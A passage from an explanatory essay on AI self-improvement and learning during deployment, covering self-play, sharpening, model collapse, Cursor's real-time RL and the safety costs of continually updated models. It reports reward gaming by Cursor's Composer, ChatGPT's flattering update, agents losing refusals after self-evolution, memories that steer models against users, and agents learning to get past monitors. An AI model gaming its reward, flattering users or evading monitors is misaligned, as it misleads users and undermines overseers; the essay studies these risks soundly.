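*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement but accepts that more computation can make more of the available information usable. More computation can't increase the total information available. O'Neill's varied examples show this on a small scale, since they added very little to the invented facts but made them much easier for a model to use.

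*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Random passwords score low because they contain no pattern to learn. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, can score much higher. Small patterns called gliders travel across its grid. A learner with unlimited computing power could apply the rules and ignore the gliders, but a limited learner predicts better by learning what gliders do. It may therefore store far more structure in its weights than the rules contain. The researchers caution that this structure need not be useful for any particular task.

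### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a system that improved enormously on data it made itself. It learned chess, Go and shogi without any human games. Its network takes a position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a prediction v of the final result. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations and produces better move probabilities π. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, training minimises

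(z − v)² − Σ π(move) × log p(move)

The second term trains the network to favour, without searching, the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The first term ties the network's predictions to real results. Without this term, the search could keep amplifying the network's misjudgements.

After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero used computation to turn those rules into quick judgements, so its improvement is consistent with the information limit. Self-play could not have taught it which opening a particular opponent likes, because the rules don't determine that.

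Whether AlphaZero is data-efficient depends on what counts as data. It needed no human games, but it played more than a hundred times as many games against itself as a grandmaster would play in 50 years at 20 games a day (365,000). Self-play replaces human data with computation, and it works this well in chess because each game takes very little computation and the rules always give the correct result.

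### Checking answers and producing them

Language models work on many tasks that have no such rules, but a model may still be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of this the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Take a model that gets 30% of its answers right, and let a verifier choose which answers to use for training. If the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the correct share of the training data is

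0.30 × a / (0.30 × a + 0.70 × b)

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 100% | 70 points |
| Accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones | 300 | 140 | 68% | 38 points |
| Accepts half of the answers at random | 150 | 350 | 30% | 0 |

Even the perfect verifier wouldn't produce a perfect model, because questions that the model never answers correctly contribute no training data.

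Suppose each new model is right as often as the data it trained on. If the second verifier makes its mistakes at random, another round raises the correct share from 68% to 91%, and a third raises it to 98%. But if it always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, only those kinds remain after the first round, so they all pass again and the model stays at 68%. A model that checks its own work is probably closer to the second case, since the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the model miss it. Li and colleagues argue that random errors in a signal tend to cancel out during training, while systematic ones accumulate.

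Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models rate 128 of their own answers to each question. The smallest models mostly had no gap on maths problems. With some checking methods, models pretrained with more computation could remove a steadily larger share of their remaining errors. Combining different checks also increased the gap. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, two methods gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

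On trivia questions, however, the gap was below one point even for a 72-billion-weight model that answered 41% correctly. Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited, although solutions are easy to check, which should make it much better suited to self-improvement. The 72-billion-weight model solved 9% of 4-by-4 puzzles, and its accepted answers were right 17 points more often.

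When the researchers repeatedly trained each model on its accepted answers, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for small and large models. Some of the first-round improvement came only from putting answers in the required format.

### Sharpening

Self-improvement of this kind may consist of making existing knowledge easier to reach. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call it sharpening, because the model learns to concentrate its probability on the answers that it already rates best:

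new answer to x ≈ the y with the highest r(y | x)

Here r is the original model's own rating. In the simplest version, it is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

A model writes one token at a time, so it may not give its most probable answer. Suppose it starts with "Since" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it starts with "By" and then finishes the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the software always picks the most likely next token, it starts with "Since" and produces one of the 6% answers.

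Searching through every possible answer is usually impractical, but comparing a few is easy. If a model gives a particular answer 36% of the time, that answer appears at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%. A system can keep the sample that the model rates most probable for each question, then fine-tune the model on those samples so that it gives such answers directly. AlphaZero also trains on the results of a search, but it uses the outcomes of games to correct its ratings, and this method has no equivalent.

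Sharpening therefore helps only when the answers a model assigns high probability tend to be right. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more often. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often outperformed picking the most likely token at each step.

### Self-play with a Python interpreter

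For some tasks, ordinary software can check answers as exactly as the rules of chess determine who won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model both to invent programming tasks and to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output. The model has to work out one of these from the others, and running the code in Python shows whether it succeeded.

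The reward for inventing a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, except that a task the model never solves earns zero. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This favours tasks that are hard but still possible for the current model.

The average score on coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. The smallest levelled off on tasks like those in training, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps. For the 7-billion-weight model, most of the gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only code. Its overall average was 50.4%, slightly above the 48.6% of the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 tasks collected by people.

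The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from trillions of tokens of human text and code. In a separate test, training the model to invent better tasks as well as solve them raised its average score only from 45.4% to 46.8%. A Llama model gained 3.2 points from the paper's method and 4.5 points from a method that used human tasks.

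### Training on majority votes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside verifier. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each of them ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, and the Solver then trains to give that answer. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers agree:

reward = 1 − 2 × |share that agree − ½|

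It also loses reward for writing questions that are too similar to each other.

Majority voting is another form of sharpening. If the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six other answers, the most common answer across enough samples will almost certainly be the right one. But if it is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, the most common answer will be that mistake, and training will reinforce it.

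For a model with 4 billion weights, the average score on maths tests changed as follows. Another AI model, Gemini, judged how many of the labels were correct:

| Round | Maths average | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42% |

The first round provided 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained over the first three, and the fourth reversed part of the improvement. Label accuracy was higher when GPT-4o was the judge, but it also fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds. This decline is partly due to how the method selects questions. It keeps only those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, because they should teach the Solver most, but a vote is also least reliable on these questions.

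Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Larger models took longer to decline, but they all eventually did. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and strengthens its biases. Still, a model that went through this method before training on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on those problems.

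Later work has not clearly solved the problem of levelling off. *SQL-Zero* (2026) applied self-play to writing database queries. Over three rounds, a model with 3 billion weights went from 43.7% accuracy to 45.3% and then 44.0%, while one with 7 billion went from 57.4% to 58.0% and then 58.4%. These results come from single runs, and the changes are too small to count as improvements by the paper's own standard. The generated questions also became less varied.

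Another approach is to have many models test each other, as in PopuLoRA, which *SPADE* (2026) describes as a population of teachers and students. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study that found self-play collapses unless the system filters its training data and ties its rewards to something real.

Other systems use tools that return more than whether an answer is correct. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching, and claims to match or beat models trained on human-made examples. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model writes code that draws pictures, and another answers questions about them. Both papers describe their methods as needing no training data, but the search engine in *Dr. Zero* gives models access to documents that people wrote, while the drawing program in *MM-Zero* can only show what follows from its code.

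### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

RL with an outside verifier brings in new information, but each update strengthens answers the model already gives at least occasionally. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives this as the reason companies also need so many worked examples from experts.

Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Many of them use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, then for that problem

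pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 128 attempts it almost always solves both. After RL, it solves one problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

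Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike RL, could give a model new ways of reasoning. This fits the information limit, because the stronger model is an outside source of information.

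But for most purposes, a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 90% has gained an ability, even if all the necessary knowledge was already in its weights. People don't usually say a model can solve a problem if it succeeds once in 128 attempts, and outside a test, someone also has to recognise which attempt is right.

RL can also build on its own gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that models can go beyond their base model when they train on problems in a suitable order. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing a success, and GRPO makes no update when all 64 fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 1%, that chance rises to 47%, and RL can then raise the success rate further. Several such steps might lead to solutions that the base model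 would almost never find.

Recent papers mostly support the sharpening view, but not conclusively. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, once a model's strategies specialise in particular problems, every update that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem. The proof assumes that RL only shifts probability among strategies the model already has, which the two sides partly disagree about. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The result covers only one model, and the RL version also seems to have been compressed, which could have caused some of the loss. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) offers a middle position, that RL adds "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

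For fairly small open models, the evidence suggests that RL mainly sharpens abilities the model already has. The studies don't cover the much larger training runs at leading companies. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities.

### Collapse, and keeping real data

Repeated training without any outside signal can make a model worse. Rare material disappears first, and mistakes pass from one generation to the next. Suppose one supplier accounts for 1 in 1,000 invoices, and a bookkeeping model has learned this frequency exactly. It generates 1,000 synthetic invoices, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them comes from this supplier is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model never learns that the supplier exists, and neither do later models trained the same way.

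Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The models degraded much less when each generation also trained on 10% of the original text.

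Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the earlier data away. For linear regression, they calculated how the error from noisy data grows when each generation produces as much data as the original set. If new data replaces the old, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If all the data accumulates, the error is the original multiplied by

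1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. They found the same difference in experiments with language models and image generators.

Their result makes it unlikely that synthetic data will ruin future models as long as developers keep their existing data. But keeping old data adds no new information. It can stop a model from forgetting a rare supplier, but the model has to learn which rule a new supplier wants from another source.

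### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton think most new information will have to come from interaction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, and people would help choose which measurements matter. For example, a fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

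The main result they cite is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language that software can check. According to their essay, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. In 2024, it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver also worked on the RL rule that Oh and colleagues discovered by machine. Both results are impressive, but they come from formal mathematics and video games, where software gives quick, exact feedback, so they don't test the more ambitious claim about learning from the world.

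A game with human opponents shows the difference. Reed describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finding his plans useless within minutes. He had the complete rules, as AlphaZero had for chess. But the outcome also depended on what the other players wanted and whom they chose to help, which he could learn only by playing against them.

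Information from the world can also arrive slowly, as it does for the lawyer with twenty trials a year. The fitness assistant might need months of daily readings to tell whether a new exercise slightly lowers someone's resting heart rate. A company with a thousand users could collect as many readings in a day, but those would measure the average effect across users, which may differ from the effect on this one person.

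## Updating models that are already in use

A few companies already train models on what their users do, and these models mostly learn what works for users on average. The clearest example is Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Cursor treats every accepted or rejected suggestion as feedback for training, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

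### Cursor's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was training Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, in a similar way. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore trains on the reactions of real users:

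1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. An RL algorithm adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed also helps training, because RL works best on attempts made by the version being updated.

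In a comparative test with live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error. Users may also have complained less partly because they waited less.

This is frequent batch training. Users supply the experience, but Cursor's staff design the rewards, the update rule, the schedule and the tests. If a company trained the bookkeeping model this way and a supervisor corrected it at 9 a.m., the same batch might include feedback from customers who want the printed date. The new version at 2 p.m. would be slightly better at what most users wanted, but would probably still get this supplier's invoices wrong. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. *The next big breakthrough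 will be AIs learning on the job* observes that every successful product of this kind has had to learn the same thing from millions of users.

### Mistakes in the reward

Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made a broken tool call. The model then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training penalized failed attempts but not broken calls, so it probably made broken calls more likely as it made failed attempts less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

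Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed the effect on editing rates and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people who need to finish their work will complain. But users can only complain about faults they notice. If a programmer keeps code with a hidden security flaw, training may count that code as a success.

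OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training, and later said this may have weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests and with the users who tried it first.

### Other companies

Some start-ups sell similar training to other businesses. In *Releasing Lab* (May 2026), Prime Intellect announced the general release of a "training platform for self-improving agents". The customer chooses what the agent practises and what counts as success by supplying a set of tasks, a harness and a rubric for scoring the results. The platform then trains the model and deploys the resulting adapter.

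Trajectory, another start-up, trains open models on feedback from its customers' products, which include legal and customer-support software. MediaPost reports that it updates models weekly and aims to do so hourly or after every interaction. According to AI Engineer, customers choose which data to use, and each update must pass their tests and approval process. Some records used in training come from an earlier version of the model, so Trajectory has adapted a form of self-distillation to handle them.

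These companies need access to a model's weights, which open models provide. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

As of December 2026, no large laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model that learns separately from each user by updating its weights. Google has published research in that direction. In October, two of the researchers behind Hope described a "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input, moves recent knowledge into previously unused weights, and then trains on practice data it generates itself. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned several new languages in sequence with almost no loss of the earlier ones, but people set the training rules, and Google hasn't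 put the method into a product.

### Learning from one user's replies

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learning after each experience by training the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on whatever the user says next. A judge model reads each reply and scores the agent's previous action +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint. The same model that is being trained, with the hint in its context, then acts as the teacher in self-distillation. Training combines the scores with the self-distillation signal and updates the model after every 16 samples.

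The researchers tested this with simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions a model with 4 billion weights needed before its first answer met the user's preference three sessions in a row:

| Method | Three users sharing a model | Each user separately |
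|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (saved memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (saved memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than saving memories, although it avoided adding text to the context. It was faster when the three users shared a model. However, each preference applied to a different kind of task, so the users' requests never conflicted, whereas those of two companies with different invoice rules would. The preferences were also very simple. For example, the assistant counted any grading of at least 100 tokens as detailed enough.

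### Obstacles to a personal model for everyone

Even if a model could learn quickly from one person, its developer would have trouble checking that an update had helped. Suppose a programmer keeps 80% of a model's edits, and an update raises this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the developer would need about 7,300 edits from each version. At 20 edits a day, collecting them would take a year per version. Cursor can collect the same evidence quickly because it has many users.

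Personal weights also take up memory. The rank-16 adapter described earlier had about 131,000 trainable weights for each large matrix. For a model with 500 such matrices, it would take up 131 MB at two bytes per weight. An H100 chip would have room for about 600 of these adapters, even if it didn't have to hold the model too. By comparison, a saved note takes up a few kilobytes.

Sharing weights saves memory but creates a privacy problem, because a model trained on one company's code might reproduce some of it for a competitor. If the company later wanted its data removed, the developer could delete a note immediately, but reliably removing the code's influence from the weights would mean returning to a version of the model from before it was trained on the code and repeating all later training without it.

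The developer would face the same choice after any bad update. If it discovered a fault fifteen versions later, or about three days at Cursor's fastest pace, going back would discard the improvements made in those three days. It could train the restored version on records from that period, but those records would come from different models, which makes RL less reliable.

Users may also cause bad updates deliberately. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that harmful examples are harder to spot when they arrive one at a time. With ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can inspect the customer's entire dataset before training. In a shared model, one malicious user among millions has little influence, although a coordinated group might have more. A personal adapter would limit the damage to one account, but its owner could use it to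 train away the model's refusals.

### Testing a model that will change

Before a release, developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If the weights then change, the results describe a model that is no longer in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so later learning can overwrite it. Notes that an agent saves cause a similar problem even when the weights stay fixed, because testers can't easily reproduce the months of connected events that will be in its memory.

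Testing the original model more thoroughly doesn't fully solve this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. The tiny model from the section on learned update rules, whose answer is a × b × x, shows why. If b is 0, a version with a = 1 and a version with a = 10 both answer 0 to every question, so no test of their answers before an update can distinguish them. After one training step towards the answer 1, with x = 1 and the same small step size as before, the first version answers 0.01 and the second answers 1.

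### Agents that became less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how agents' behaviour changed as they learned from their own experience. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that worked. In another, software spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent combined several model calls. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code:

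| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| The way it combined model calls | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved procedure generated three answers and combined them into one. It tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was a good rule for programming exercises but a bad one for malware. In the experiment with notes, the original agent had no notes, so the longer prompt may explain part of the change.

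Weight updates also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues repeated the training from *Absolute Zero*, in which a model invents and solves coding tasks, and tested safety every 10 steps. Over 200 steps, the share of safe responses gradually fell, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training then raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

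With saved memories, the change could be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was giving refunds too readily. This was a single run with ten test questions, but it shows a risk of learning from very little data, which is that one misleading rating can change the agent's behavior. The same rating would hardly affect a learner that needs a thousand examples.

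The researchers also wrote 40 histories in which questionable actions had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models of the time as memories. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases with these memories, and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these figures show how easily memories can influence a model but don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

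### Notes compared with weights

The forum post argues for notes over weight updates because people and monitoring software can read notes. After the refund incident, a developer could search the agent's memory for the rating and delete it. If the same lesson were in the weights, the developer might notice only that refunds had increased.

But someone can read a note and still fail to predict its effects. The coding agent's notes contained strategies for fixing software, and a reviewer might well have approved them. Notes are also easier to copy than weights. If many agents share a memory, one agent's bad conclusion can reach all of them immediately.

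### What safeguards cost

Cursor already requires each new version to pass tests before release, which delays updates. If a full safety evaluation took a week, 33 more five-hour cycles could finish in the meantime. A developer would have to either make users wait a week for each improvement or release most versions after lighter tests.

Light tests can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers this by half a percentage point. A test with 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so no single update would look alarming. After 30 updates, or about six days at Cursor's pace, the model would refuse only 80%. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the decline and barely slow the updates.

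Developers could also run the full evaluation at regular intervals while updates continue. This doesn't slow learning unless a test fails, but people may use an unsafe version until the next evaluation. It also becomes expensive with personal models. If each evaluation took one hour on a $2.50-an-hour chip, testing a million personal models once would cost $2.5 million.

Restricting updates to a small adapter makes them easy to undo but limits what the model can learn. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Small changes can also have large effects, as in Fan and colleagues' most successful edit.

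The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that has edited itself. A person could review a few versions a day, but not a new version after each of Tab's 400 million daily requests.

Another safeguard is to skip training on any output that a monitor rejects. The agent then learns less from its worst mistakes. The developer also has to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, or the agent may learn how to get past the monitor.

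According to the forum post, companies may keep their least restricted learners mostly in-house and release copies as often as they can test them. Customers would then get a tested model with fixed weights. The supervisor's correction would still have to go into a note, or wait for a later release that might not include it.
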